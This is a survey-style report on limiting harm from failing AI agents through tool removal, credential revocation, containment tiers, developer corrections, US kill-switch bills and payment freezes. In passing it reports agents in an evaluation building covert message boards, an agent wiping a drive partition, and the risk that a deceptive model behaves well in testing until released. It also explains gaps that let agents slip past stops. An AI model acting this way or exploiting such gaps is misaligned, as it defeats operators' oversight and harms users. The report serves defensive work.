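# Emergency mitigation for failing AI agents: disabling functions, freezing money and credit, and limiting the spread of harm

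## What emergency mitigation is and why delay matters

Emergency mitigation is what people or automatic systems do to limit the damage after an AI agent has begun to do harm, before anyone has found and fixed the cause. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take many steps using tools, accounts and networks. It can place orders, edit files, send messages and start other agents, and it can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before a person notices. The main measures are disabling some or all of the agent's functions, freezing the money and credit it can spend, disconnecting it from other systems, and claiming insurance for any remaining loss.

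Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security, which has had published standards for incident response for years. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response to AI models as a four-stage process: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery with follow-up. Its restrictions depend on the developer controlling access to the model, so they are largely unenforceable when anyone can download the model's files.

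Emergency mitigation has a different aim from prevention, repair and compensation. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) separate prevention controls, which act on the path that leads to a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. Emergency mitigation is recovery in their terms, although some of its tools, such as a spending limit, only work if someone set them up beforehand. Repair removes the cause of the failure, for example by correcting a faulty instruction or cleaning a corrupted record. Compensation makes up for harm that has already happened, as when an insurer pays a claim.

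Containment is the part of emergency mitigation that stops further harmful effects and their spread, and it can succeed while the fault remains. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for an AI system to be contained first and neutralised later. Blocking a harmful action therefore doesn't mean the fault has been fixed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats blocking an event, repairing a memory entry and repairing everything derived from that entry as separate outcomes, each needing its own proof.

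### Where an operator can intervene

An agent has several parts, and an operator can act on each of them separately.

- The model turns its inputs into a proposed next step. An operator can withdraw it, go back to an earlier version or limit how many requests it answers.
- The harness is the software around the model that passes it information and carries out the actions it chooses. Stopping the harness ends the loop of planning, acting and observing.
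- Tools are the functions the agent can call, such as sending mail, running code or changing a database. An operator can remove one and leave the others.
- Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that outside services accept as proof of permission. Revocation withdraws a credential, so that services refuse later requests made with it.
- Network access determines which machines and services the agent can reach.
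- Money includes account balances, cards and credit, and also metered services such as computing time. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, counts running up the victim's bills among the attackers' goals, under the name "Denial of Cash".

Operators can also combine these measures into graded containment, a series of increasingly severe restrictions that runs from closer monitoring to full isolation. The choice is hard because acting on one part of a system often leaves another working. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives a successful cancellation message, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process exit. All three signals are accurate, but the task can still go ahead because an outside queue accepted a message before the shutdown and a remote worker can act on it. An action already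 started or submitted when the order to stop arrives is called an in-flight action.

### From onset to recovery

An emergency starts at onset, with the first harmful action. The detection delay runs from onset until a person or a monitor detects that something is wrong. The decision delay runs from detection until a person or an automatic rule determines the response. The chosen measure then needs time to take effect, and recovery follows with cancelling, refunding and restoring.

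Detecting a problem is separate from deciding to act on it, and an alert alone does not stop an agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation turned a shared software repository into a message board. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance was not apparent and the run continued. Staff later halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but newly started agents built another message board within two days.

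Measured delays vary enormously depending on who or what makes the decision. *Agentic RDZ* (2026) reports tests of an AI agent that manages interference between radio users. Over ten trials, the agent took a median of 73.74 seconds to detect the interference, choose a response, carry it out and verify the result. A pre-computed automatic reflex in the same system needed only 0.14 milliseconds to decide, so its total response time depended almost entirely on the sensors and a 100-millisecond control interval. The reflex applies one protective action but can't diagnose the problem, so it leaves that to the slower agent.

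Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, timed a system that checks for an incident after each of an agent's steps and then has the agent contain and reverse it. Checking took about 7 to 12 seconds on average and the response about 11 to 26, depending on the kind of agent. These look like best-case figures because the researchers wrote rules in advance for known types of incident and relied on the failing agent itself to do the checking and cleanup, which it may not do reliably if its judgement is the problem.

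*CENTRY* (2026) expresses the split as an upper bound on the expected time from onset to containment, with one term for detection and one for the phase after it. The bound assumes, among other things, that the controls work from the moment of detection onward, but much of the uncertainty in a real emergency is about whether they will.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The harm a delay causes depends on what the agent does during it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone or compensated for. A reversible action has an exact inverse; for example, someone can delete a file the agent created. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further step can lead to an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a booking and pays a fee. An action is irreversible if compensation is impossible or prohibitively burdensome.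 The paper's examples are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup. The idea of compensation goes back to the saga, a 1987 database technique that pairs each step of a long transaction with a step that compensates for it.

Zhai and colleagues also assign an undo cost of zero to a class of actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. That is correct only if nobody minds the agent knowing what it read. Xiao and colleagues count reading sensitive files as an incident that can't be remedied. In their tests of coding agents, they classified 18 of 25 risk categories as beyond remedy.

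Exact restoration turns out to be demanding. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists.
2. The party responsible can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A deleted public post fails the last condition, however good the backup is. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use, and of the 203 above the lowest level, they put 115 in the most severe class. The exact share deserves little weight, because when one of them reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI assistance, he matched the draft label on 75 and rated 67 higher. They also stress that reversibility differs from severity, since a compensable action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

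Agents can also destroy the means of recovery. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recounts how Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's cache, deleted the user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the data largely failed. Recovery has risks too. If an operator restores an agent to a checkpoint saved before it made a payment, the agent has no record of the payment and may make it again, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes. Restoring an old copy of a file can also erase what a colleague has written since.

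Stopping an agent can still limit irreversible harm when that harm comes from a series of smaller acts. If an agent has sent a hundred messages to the wrong people, nobody can recall them, but a stop prevents the next hundred. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that only prevention works against irreversible harm. For a single catastrophic act, this conclusion follows almost directly from their proof's assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action.

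### The loss sum

For harm that accumulates at a steady rate, the delays and the classes of action fit into one line of arithmetic:

loss = rate of harm × (detection delay + decision delay + time for the measure to take effect) + in-flight actions − amount recovered

A hypothetical purchasing agent places a wrong $400 order every 30 seconds, or $800 a minute. Staff notice after 12 minutes, spend 5 minutes deciding to block it, and the block takes 1 minute to work. In those 18 minutes the agent places 36 orders worth $14,400. If the suppliers agree to cancel 20 of them, the company recovers $8,000, and the residual loss (what remains after all recovery) is $6,400. This assumes that no orders are still pending when the block takes effect. Three orders waiting in a supplier's queue would add $1,200.

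Suppose that better monitoring halves the detection delay from 12 minutes to 6. The agent then places 24 orders, worth $9,600 before any cancellations, which is $4,800 less than before. Halving the decision delay would save $2,000, and halving the time for the block to work would save only $400. The longest delay is therefore the first place to look for savings.

With a pre-commit limit, the system checks each action before it takes effect and refuses any that would exceed the limit. If the limit is $3,000 a day and there are no other purchases that day, seven orders go through, totaling $2,800, and the system refuses the eighth because it would bring the total to $3,200. This happens in under four minutes, and the loss stays at $2,800 whether staff take 12 minutes or 12 hours to notice, as long as the failure doesn't run past midnight into a new day's allowance. But the limit also blocks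 legitimate orders that would exceed it, and someone must have set it before the failure.

The sum doesn't account for orders that ship during the delay and may no longer be cancellable, so a long delay can shrink the recovered amount while it raises the gross loss. An operator may also stop the agent without stopping its effects. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an Australian telecommunications firm whose incident-management bot kept dispatching field technicians in error while staff were trying to stop it, and stopping the bot did not recall the people and equipment already on the road. The sum also assumes that losses accrue at a constant rate. If a second agent starts copying the faulty purchases after nine minutes, the remaining nine minutes cost twice as much and the gross loss rises from $14,400 to $21,600.

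### How one failure becomes several

In a cascade, one failure causes a chain of failures in other agents, systems or firms. The danger is greatest in a fleet (many agents run at the same time by or for the same organisation), but a cascade can also spread from one organisation to another.

Harm spreads most visibly through delegation. An agent can hand work to other agents or create new ones, and these may hold their own credentials and keep running after the first agent stops. Reid and colleagues note that agents receiving a request tend to assume the sender had permission to make it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence. It puts delegation and the creation of sub-agents at the top of its scale and labels them "amplifying".

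Shared data and memory can carry a fault between agents that never contact each other directly. Zhan and colleagues tested this on a smart-home service in which a planning agent supplied a schedule with one corrupted entry. An assistant read the schedule, and its conversational memory carried the error into every later request. When an alert fired 15 seconds after the assistant began serving, the error had typically reached 15 of 81 tasks, and 7 wrong lamp commands had gone out. Another 13 wrong commands were still preventable, the first of them due 7.6 seconds later. Blocking the planner's faulty output then prevented none of the 13, because the assistant had already read it.

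Many agents that share a trigger or supplier can fail together even if nothing passes between them. They may run on the same model, receive the same faulty update or read the same false price. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Cutting the links between agents does not help in these cases, nor does adding more agents of the same kind as a check. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of fleets, though its parameters are only illustrative.

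The last route is through the emergency measure itself. When an operator withdraws a service, the agents, customers or firms that depend on it may fail in turn, so a stop can cause a new cascade. In the smart-home test, blocking every device command kept the lamps safe but also cut off an unrelated automation agent that had been working properly. To reduce this risk, O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange fallback options for dependent users in advance. In their hypothetical example, a developer limits how often customers may query a model but exempts pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. The loss sum doesn't include damage from the shutdown, so an operator has to weigh that damage separately before choosing how much to shut down.

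### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on these measures ranges from statements of intent to records of real emergencies. Design documents, laws and contracts establish what a control is supposed to do and who may use it, but they are weak evidence that it works. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used software frameworks for building agents. The frameworks' wording leads operators to expect that a paused, cancelled or timed-out run will have no further effects, but none of the six fully met that expectation.

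Theory and simulation show what follows from stated assumptions and can cover disasters that nobody would stage, but their numbers are only as reliable as the inputs. Controlled experiments test a measure more directly, because the researcher can run the same failure with and without it. Khan's basic tests, however, use no AI model, so they show that a failure can happen but not how often. He measured frequency in separate tests with live models, where an action got past an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and did not trigger the fault.

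Financial markets have long used halts and kill switches under pressure, with real money at stake. Their experience is direct evidence about stopping fast automated activity, but it is only indirect evidence about AI agents because much of it involves simpler trading programs. Incident reports describe actual agents and actual losses. However, the people who write them often have an interest in how the events are described, and nobody can rerun an incident without the measure to see what difference it made. Surveys cover many more organisations, but they record what respondents believe or are willing to say about their own readiness.

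## Disabling functions in the agent and its environment: design documents and laws

Controls close to the agent's planning are narrow, so they interrupt little other work, but they work only if the harness is working. Controls further out depend less on the agent's own software but stop more sound work.

### Points of intervention

The mildest way to stop an agent is to let it finish its current task while the harness blocks any new goal or further round of planning. This disrupts very little because no job stops halfway. But if the purchasing agent from the earlier example is restocking a whole warehouse, it will keep placing wrong orders until it has finished.

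Removing a tool works faster. An agent that loses its ordering tool can't place more orders through it, but can still search catalogues and answer questions. Sometimes the operator can substitute a read-only version, which lets the agent look at the supplier's records without changing them. However, the agent may be able to do the same thing with another tool, for example by running commands on a computer to send the order straight to the supplier's website. Removing a tool also causes legitimate tasks that need it to fail, and an agent that receives an unexplained error may keep retrying.

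Revoking an agent's credentials blocks its actions from outside its software. The supplier rejects the agent's key, so the order fails even if the harness is not responding to instructions. However, the agent may hold other keys, and a service that checks the key only at login may leave an open session running. Other programs that use the same key will also lose access, which is a good reason to give each agent its own.

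Revocation also can't recall orders the agent has already placed. Freezing the queue stops those still waiting in it, but an operator can freeze only the queues it controls, which usually don't include a supplier's. During the freeze, the agent keeps running and may add more orders, and other departments' legitimate jobs are held up too. When staff reopen the queue, any wrong orders still in it go out.

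Cutting outgoing network access stops the agent from reaching anything outside, including through tools and keys the operator has forgotten. The agent can still delete or change files on its own machine. If the model runs in its developer's data centre, a complete cut also separates the harness from the model, so the agent stops planning. The cut may also keep logs from reaching investigators, unless the logs travel by a separate route.

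Isolating the host cuts the whole machine off from others, so damage can't spread to neighbouring machines and no outsider or other agent can send the host instructions. Every other program on that machine also loses its connections, but subagents on other machines keep running.

Withdrawing the model is the broadest measure, because every agent that depends on it loses the ability to plan, including well-behaved agents at other companies. But if the purchasing agent has written a script that places an order every night, the script will still place orders, because ordinary programs don't need a model. Some harnesses also switch to a backup model when the first is unavailable, and the faulty agent may then resume with the same bad instruction.

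A reasonable first response to the purchasing agent would be to remove the ordering tool, revoke the supplier key and freeze the company's own queue. An operator who doesn't know which route the orders are taking would have to go further and cut the network. Freezing the agent's money complements all of these steps because it can stop a purchase by any route that needs payment.

### MI9 and its four levels of containment

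Choosing among these measures under pressure is easier with a scale prepared in advance. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose one. They wrote the paper at Barclays, the British bank, but give their own views and not the bank's. MI9 is a layer of monitoring and rules that an organisation adds to agents it already runs, and it has four levels of containment:

1. State-preserving monitoring lets the agent keep working while the system collects more data about it and a person checks its high-risk decisions.
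2. Planning intervention lets the agent finish its current task but blocks new plans and changes of goal until someone has reviewed it.
3. Tool restriction revokes access to particular kinds of tool and supplies read-only or safer versions where possible.
4. Execution isolation moves the agent into a controlled environment, where its tool calls get realistic replies but have no outside effect.

Wang and colleagues keep termination separate from the four levels and reserve it for critical violations that those levels have failed to control. They do so because an abrupt shutdown can corrupt the agent's records, leave important tasks half done or remove a check on other agents.

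Their example is a trading agent whose abrupt termination leaves positions unhedged. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the agent buys $10 million of shares and is about to hedge them with a position that would gain if the market fell. If the operator terminates the agent between the two trades, the bank is left with unhedged shares, and a 2% fall costs it $200,000. Under planning intervention, the agent would complete the hedge and then stop. But if the agent is hedging wrongly, letting it finish adds to the loss, so the bank also needs a person or a separate program that can close the position.

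Tool restriction can cause the same problem as termination. In one of the paper's illustrations, a trading agent starts creating subagents at three times its normal rate. MI9 responds by withdrawing the agent's ability to trade and putting it into simulation. If the agent were between the two trades at that moment, it couldn't place the hedge.

#### How tier and context set the level

MI9 sets the level partly by the agent's risk tier. Assessors score the agent from 0 to 3 on twelve capabilities, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much it carries over from one session to the next). The risk index is the total divided by the maximum of 36. An agent that scores 9, 7 and 10 in the three groups has an index of 26/36, or 0.72, which puts it in the third of four tiers. The top tier starts above 0.75. Since the index measures only capability, an agent with no dangerous tools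 can still be placed in a high tier.

Context accounts for the possible harm. The paper's sample scheme scores five factors from 1 to 3: business impact, money at risk, regulatory scope, difficulty of recovery and time pressure. For example, less than $10,000 at risk scores 1, and more than $100,000 scores 3.

Wang and colleagues also give sample thresholds for an investment bank. In normal market hours, a top-tier trading agent is monitored more closely if it strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy, restricted if it gains access to a financial instrument without authorisation, and isolated if a position exceeds 150% of its limit. A pre-commit limit would have blocked the excess before the position went over its limit. A customer-service agent two tiers lower is isolated if it accesses an account without authorisation.

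For the same violation, MI9 contains a higher-tier agent more aggressively. This caution is sensible, but the most autonomous agents may also be doing the work that is hardest to interrupt. The paper's general formula selects the most probable containment level given the tier, context and policy, and leaves each organisation to build the model that estimates those probabilities. On a plain reading, if monitoring has a 60% chance of being the right response and isolation 40%, the formula selects monitoring, even if too little containment would do a hundred times as much harm as too much. An operator would do better to compare the expected losses from each response.

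#### Passing restrictions down to subagents

If the purchasing agent loses its ordering tool but a subagent still has one, the agent can ask the subagent to order. MI9 therefore tracks which agent created each subagent and what permissions it passed on, so that a restriction on the parent can revoke the same permission from its subagents, and from theirs. Delegated permissions also expire, which limits the damage if someone forgets to revoke one. A violation by a subagent can also trigger closer monitoring of the parent that delegated the work.

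All of this depends on knowing that the subagents exist. MI9 detects them from events that the agent's software reports, and some widely used software reports mainly actions and little about planning. A subagent that starts outside the monitored software wouldn't appear in the chain.

#### The synthetic test

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of which contained no attack. Google's Gemini language models wrote the scenarios, generated the monitoring logs and scored the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing monitoring tools.

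The proactive intervention score is more relevant to emergency mitigation because it measures the share of attempted violations that a system blocked before they were complete. MI9 scored 0.578, and the other two scored 0.116 and 0.020. Although MI9 detected nearly all attempted violations, it did not block about 42% of them in time.

The test involved no live deployment, and the paper calls for validation in production. Only nine scenarios concerned privilege escalation, in which an agent obtains permissions nobody gave it, so the test is weak evidence about the chain of subagents. The test also did not measure how much harm remained after containment or what useful work it interrupted.

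MI9's rule checker may miss a violation when events arrive too late for the system to put them in order, but Wang and colleagues claim that it will never halt legitimate work by mistake. They defend this design choice by arguing that a needless halt is often the worse error. That seems plausible for routine office work, but tolerating missed violations is a poor default when the next action may be irreversible.

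### What a model developer can do

The company that runs an agent usually can't change the model inside it, but the model's developer can. O'Brien and colleagues call such changes deployment corrections and sort them into five groups. The examples in the table are theirs, and the last column adds the main drawback of each.

| Correction | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Suspend an account; keep access only for an approved list | Legitimate users lose access |
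| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts or tool calls per hour | Harm continues at a lower rate |
| Limit features | Filter outputs; shorten the text the model can take into account; stop it setting itself new sub-goals | Longer or more complex tasks fail |
| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications; stop the model from using tools | Products that rely on those uses break |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model; cut the power; destroy it | Everything that depends on it stops |

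A frequency limit lowers the rate of harm in the loss sum. The purchasing agent places 120 orders an hour, worth $48,000 in total. If the developer caps it at 12, the loss falls to $4,800 an hour, which allows more time for a decision but doesn't end the emergency.

Suspending an account is often the best first step because it doesn't affect other customers. It works when the harm comes from one customer's agent, but not when the fault is in the model. Letting only selected customers keep access can also be risky. In one hypothetical case in the paper, a developer decides against keeping access open for approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts. In another, an automatic rule suspends the service for everyone except a small group of essential users, who still receive faulty answers in about 15% of cases.

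Rolling back to an earlier version keeps the service running, but the earlier version may have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing several versions at once while the cause is unknown. An older model may also be less capable, so products built for the newer one can fail in new ways.

Developers have withdrawn models quickly before. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took down its Galactica model after three days because it generated false information. As the paper points out, neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Withdrawing a widely used model today may be a much harder decision, since it can break applications and send customers to a competitor.

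The paper suggests dealing with some of this in contracts. A developer can reserve the right to restrict the model in an emergency and can exempt emergencies from its promises of continuous service. Without that exemption, a developer might bring back a dangerous model to meet a contractual deadline for restoring service.

A developer still controls only the model, and may be unable to see the customer's queues or revoke the keys that the customer gave the agent. Some partners also hold copies of a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves, and run them on their own machines. The developer can't switch those copies off without the partners' help, so it needs to arrange that help in advance.

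### Preserving evidence and deciding who may stop or restart

An operator who wipes a faulty agent at once may destroy the only record of what it did. Staff should first block further harm, then copy the evidence, and only then delete anything. The evidence consists of the agent's logs, instructions, memory, recent tool calls and queued actions, along with a list of its subagents and credentials. Staff need the list of subagents to check whether any are still running, and the queue to work out which orders to cancel.

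Stopping harm sometimes conflicts with investigating it. O'Brien and colleagues mention that security teams may leave an intruder undisturbed for a while to learn who it is and what it wants. That can be worthwhile when the intruder is only looking around, but it's much harder to justify while an agent is spending money or deleting data. MI9's execution isolation offers a way to keep watching the agent without the outside harm. Good behaviour in isolation is weak grounds for release, though, because a deceptive model might recognise a test environment and behave well until it gets out, as O'Brien and colleagues warn.

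Operators must also decide in advance who may order a stop, because an argument about authority lengthens the decision delay. O'Brien and colleagues describe the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line call a halt. Amazon adopted the same idea in customer service, where support staff can withdraw a product after complaints about defects. For AI models, the paper leaves the division of authority to each developer but gives a hypothetical example of how it could work. A fault begins at 1 a.m., while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The security team still takes until 5 a.m. to analyse it, but its leader then follows a written plan and shuts down the model without waking them.

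When four hours is too long to wait, the first response has to be automatic. O'Brien and colleagues favour automation when people would be too slow and the threshold is clear, as with theft of a model's weights, since nobody can take back the copy. They also want a manual trigger, because some failures won't match any threshold staff set in advance.

Restarting a withdrawn model calls for stricter rules than stopping one. The paper recommends extensive testing before a developer restores a model, ideally with outside auditors, and an "extremely high bar" if the model has shown it can cause a catastrophe. It compares this with vaccine trials, where a company or its independent safety board can pause a trial after one participant falls ill, but regulators review the decision to resume. AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one of its COVID-19 trials.

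This arrangement makes sense when a mistaken stop does little harm. If any employee can withdraw a model that hospitals use, and only a long review can restore it, one false alarm could do serious damage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. Similarly, an operator could let any member of staff pause an agent's orders but allow only a small on-call group to shut the agent down completely.

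### Incidents too large for one operator

The measures so far assume that someone controls the failing system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* deals with catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. It describes three classes of containment. Class 0 covers anything one organisation can handle by itself, up to disrupting a single data centre. Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown that could include electricity and production. According to the paper, a Class 2 shutdown would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people and should be reserved for an imminent loss of human control over the world.

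Almost every failure of a business's agent belongs in Class 0. The larger classes matter because a response may have to jump from one building to a large part of a network. According to the paper, agents that have spread beyond one data centre are unlikely to be in only two or three.

The paper proposes different responses to accidents and to AI systems that resist control. In an accident, such as a runaway feedback loop between agents, circuit breakers would automatically slow or separate the systems, and people could reset the breakers soon afterwards. If a system resisted control, officials would impose restrictions step by step and keep each one until they had verified that the threat was gone. The paper warns against relying on automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm would be a disaster.

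If someone compromises the circuit breaker, the paper recommends that the system disconnect by default. MI9's rule checker instead lets work continue when the order of events is unclear. Disconnecting is safer for an agent that can move money or delete data, but an agent that helps keep a hospital running needs a backup before anyone disconnects it.

Containment on this scale is also risky to end, because the emergency starts again if officials restore the network before they have removed the threat. The paper therefore recommends neutralising the threat first, then bringing systems back in a diagnostic "safe mode". The proposal is conceptual and untested. It also leaves detection and verification out of its scope, even though its most drastic measures require extremely high confidence that the threat is real.

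### What laws and bills require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring, so that the person overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For a trading agent, a safe state might be one in which its positions are hedged. A provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A business that uses the system must suspend its use if the business has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

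EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An ordinary purchasing agent would probably fall outside the high-risk class anyway.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has only bills so far. The most detailed is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which borrows the term "deployment corrections". Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor it. The official House record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill tracker PolicyRisk listed it as still in committee.

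The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. A company falls under it if it operates such a system, offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing outputs
- end users' access to it
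- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut it down

The bill only tells the department to consider requiring graded measures, such as reducing computing power, disabling individual capabilities, or moving to a backup system or earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the first two among the companies' duties, although the bill itself does not require them. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

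The department could issue an emergency order once it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Unintended conduct by the AI counts if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. An incident also counts if the AI sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides from a monitoring system, or enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that neither developer nor operator intended. A broad reading of "loss-of-control scenario" could include fairly ordinary failures of a covered model, but the bill limits the effect by requiring the response to be proportionate.

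The bill doesn't count incidents that happen during structured testing. This could exclude the kind of event that brought attention to the bill, an event that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "an AI testing scare". The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured test, as taking place in a controlled environment, so it might still cover an agent that has escaped that environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that the term includes an escape during a test.

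A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), notify users where practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department then checks this, for example by audit or inspection. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department hasn't decided within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

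Breaching the emergency provisions could cost a company up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days at that rate would equal a year's revenue from the system. The bill has no separate procedure for lifting an order once the danger is over, which leaves it less clear who may allow a system to restart than who may order it stopped.

The federal power would also be slow compared with a failing agent. The Homeland Security secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, and the company then acts "as soon as practicable". The purchasing agent in the earlier example did all its damage in 18 minutes. Such an order is better suited to an incident that lasts for days, or to a company that refuses to act.

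#### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. Fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

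WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two other proposals. The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", even before harm occurs. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced on 9 September but had not yet introduced a week later, would ask the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways for organisations to discover, track and control their agents.

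None of these bills was close to becoming law in mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to act before the November midterm elections as essentially gone.

### The dispute over a mandatory kill switch

Supporters of an AI kill switch want it ready as a last resort before anyone needs it, with no doubt about who may use it. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, a press report on his website, Congressman Ted Lieu calls a kill switch "imperative" and wants the law to leave no doubt that federal officials may shut down a rogue model. Kennedy's worst case is a model that improves itself until people can no longer control it.

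There is also an economic argument for legislation. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a cautious company may lose customers to a less cautious rival when it withdraws a model. A legal duty on all large developers would reduce that disadvantage but not remove it, since customers could still leave a company that had to withdraw its model.

Paul objects that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines, medical software and much of the rest of the economy. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to Anews. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study could bring further delay. The House bill's high thresholds answer part of Paul's objection, because a small maker of prescription software would not have to build a kill switch. But if its software runs on a covered model,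 the software would still stop working when that model was shut down.

The loss of services is therefore a serious drawback even of a narrow law. TechRepublic raises it as a concern for businesses that depend on these models. Supporters can reply that the bill provides for proportionate orders and has the department consider backup systems, but that reply depends on reliable backups already being in place. The bill doesn't require hospitals or banks to keep them, and nobody can build one in the hour after a shutdown.

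Critics of relying on a kill switch can also point out that there is no single place to shut agents down. Agents run on many different models, including downloaded copies that no developer can switch off, and many other companies run their tools and queues. Supporters can agree, since Anadolu Agency explains that the bill creates no single government button and that each company would carry out orders on its own systems. This could work well if one leading model failed across thousands of customers, because those customers couldn't fix the model themselves. It would help much less with one badly configured agent, which its operator can restrict sooner and more precisely by removing a tool or revoking a key.

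On that reasoning, a mandate is worth having for failures of the model but is a poor substitute for the operator's own controls. The supporters' case also depends on the switch working. The House bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down and has the department check compliance after an emergency order, but it does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown beforehand. The department would publish shutdown standards, but they would be voluntary.

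## Freezing an agent's money and credit: payment rules and contracts

Freezing an agent's money stops only the funds that haven't left yet. How much that is depends on the type of payment and who can block it.

### Sources of spending power

An agent can get access to money in at least seven ways, and many agents have more than one.

| Source | Who can freeze it | Usual speed | What the freeze can miss |
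|---|---|---|---|
| Company card or virtual card (a card number for a single purpose) | The company's card administrator or the issuing bank | Seconds to minutes | Payments the bank has already approved |
| Delegated payment token (a limited stand-in for a card) | Its issuer, or the bank behind the card | Seconds to minutes | New tokens the agent creates |
| Bank mandate (standing permission to collect from an account) | The account holder, through the bank | Up to several business days | Collections already under way |
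| Prepaid balance | The provider, or whoever controls top-ups | Seconds to minutes | Automatic top-ups |
| Crypto wallet | Anyone who holds the private key | The time it takes to move the remaining funds | Copies of the key |
| Credit line | The lender, or the borrower by instruction | Minutes to days, depending on the contract | Draws already under way |
| Cloud or API account that bills later | The account owner or the provider | Seconds for a key, longer for running machines | Usage that continues without the key |

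Bank mandates can be slow to stop. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a customer has the right to stop a scheduled collection only by giving the bank three business days' notice. A company has to rely instead on its contract with the bank. In an emergency it may be quicker to move the money to another account, although the collection will then fail and the company may owe a fee.

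Cloud spending is hard to freeze because the provider bills for usage afterwards, so there is no payment to decline while the agent is running up charges. Suppose an agent starts 50 machines that cost $4 an hour each. If staff revoke its key at 8 p.m. but leave the machines running, the company owes another $2,400 by 8 a.m. Budget alerts on the large cloud services generally send a warning without stopping the usage, and they can rely on figures that are hours old. A quota on the number of machines works better because the provider refuses any request that would exceed it.

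A prepaid balance is a sensible choice for a new agent because it limits how much the agent can spend. An automatic top-up removes that limit, so staff need to switch it off before they do anything else.

### A card payment, stage by stage

Suppose the purchasing agent from the earlier example pays for each $400 order by card. The supplier first asks the bank that issued the card for authorisation, and the bank either declines or reserves $400. A freeze works best at this stage because the bank declines new requests, although some banks' card locks let subscriptions and other recurring payments continue.

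The supplier then claims the reserved money, often when the goods ship, in a step called capture. Freezing the card doesn't normally cancel an earlier authorisation, so the supplier can still collect the $400. To prevent the payment, the company has to ask the supplier to void the authorisation, which releases the money.

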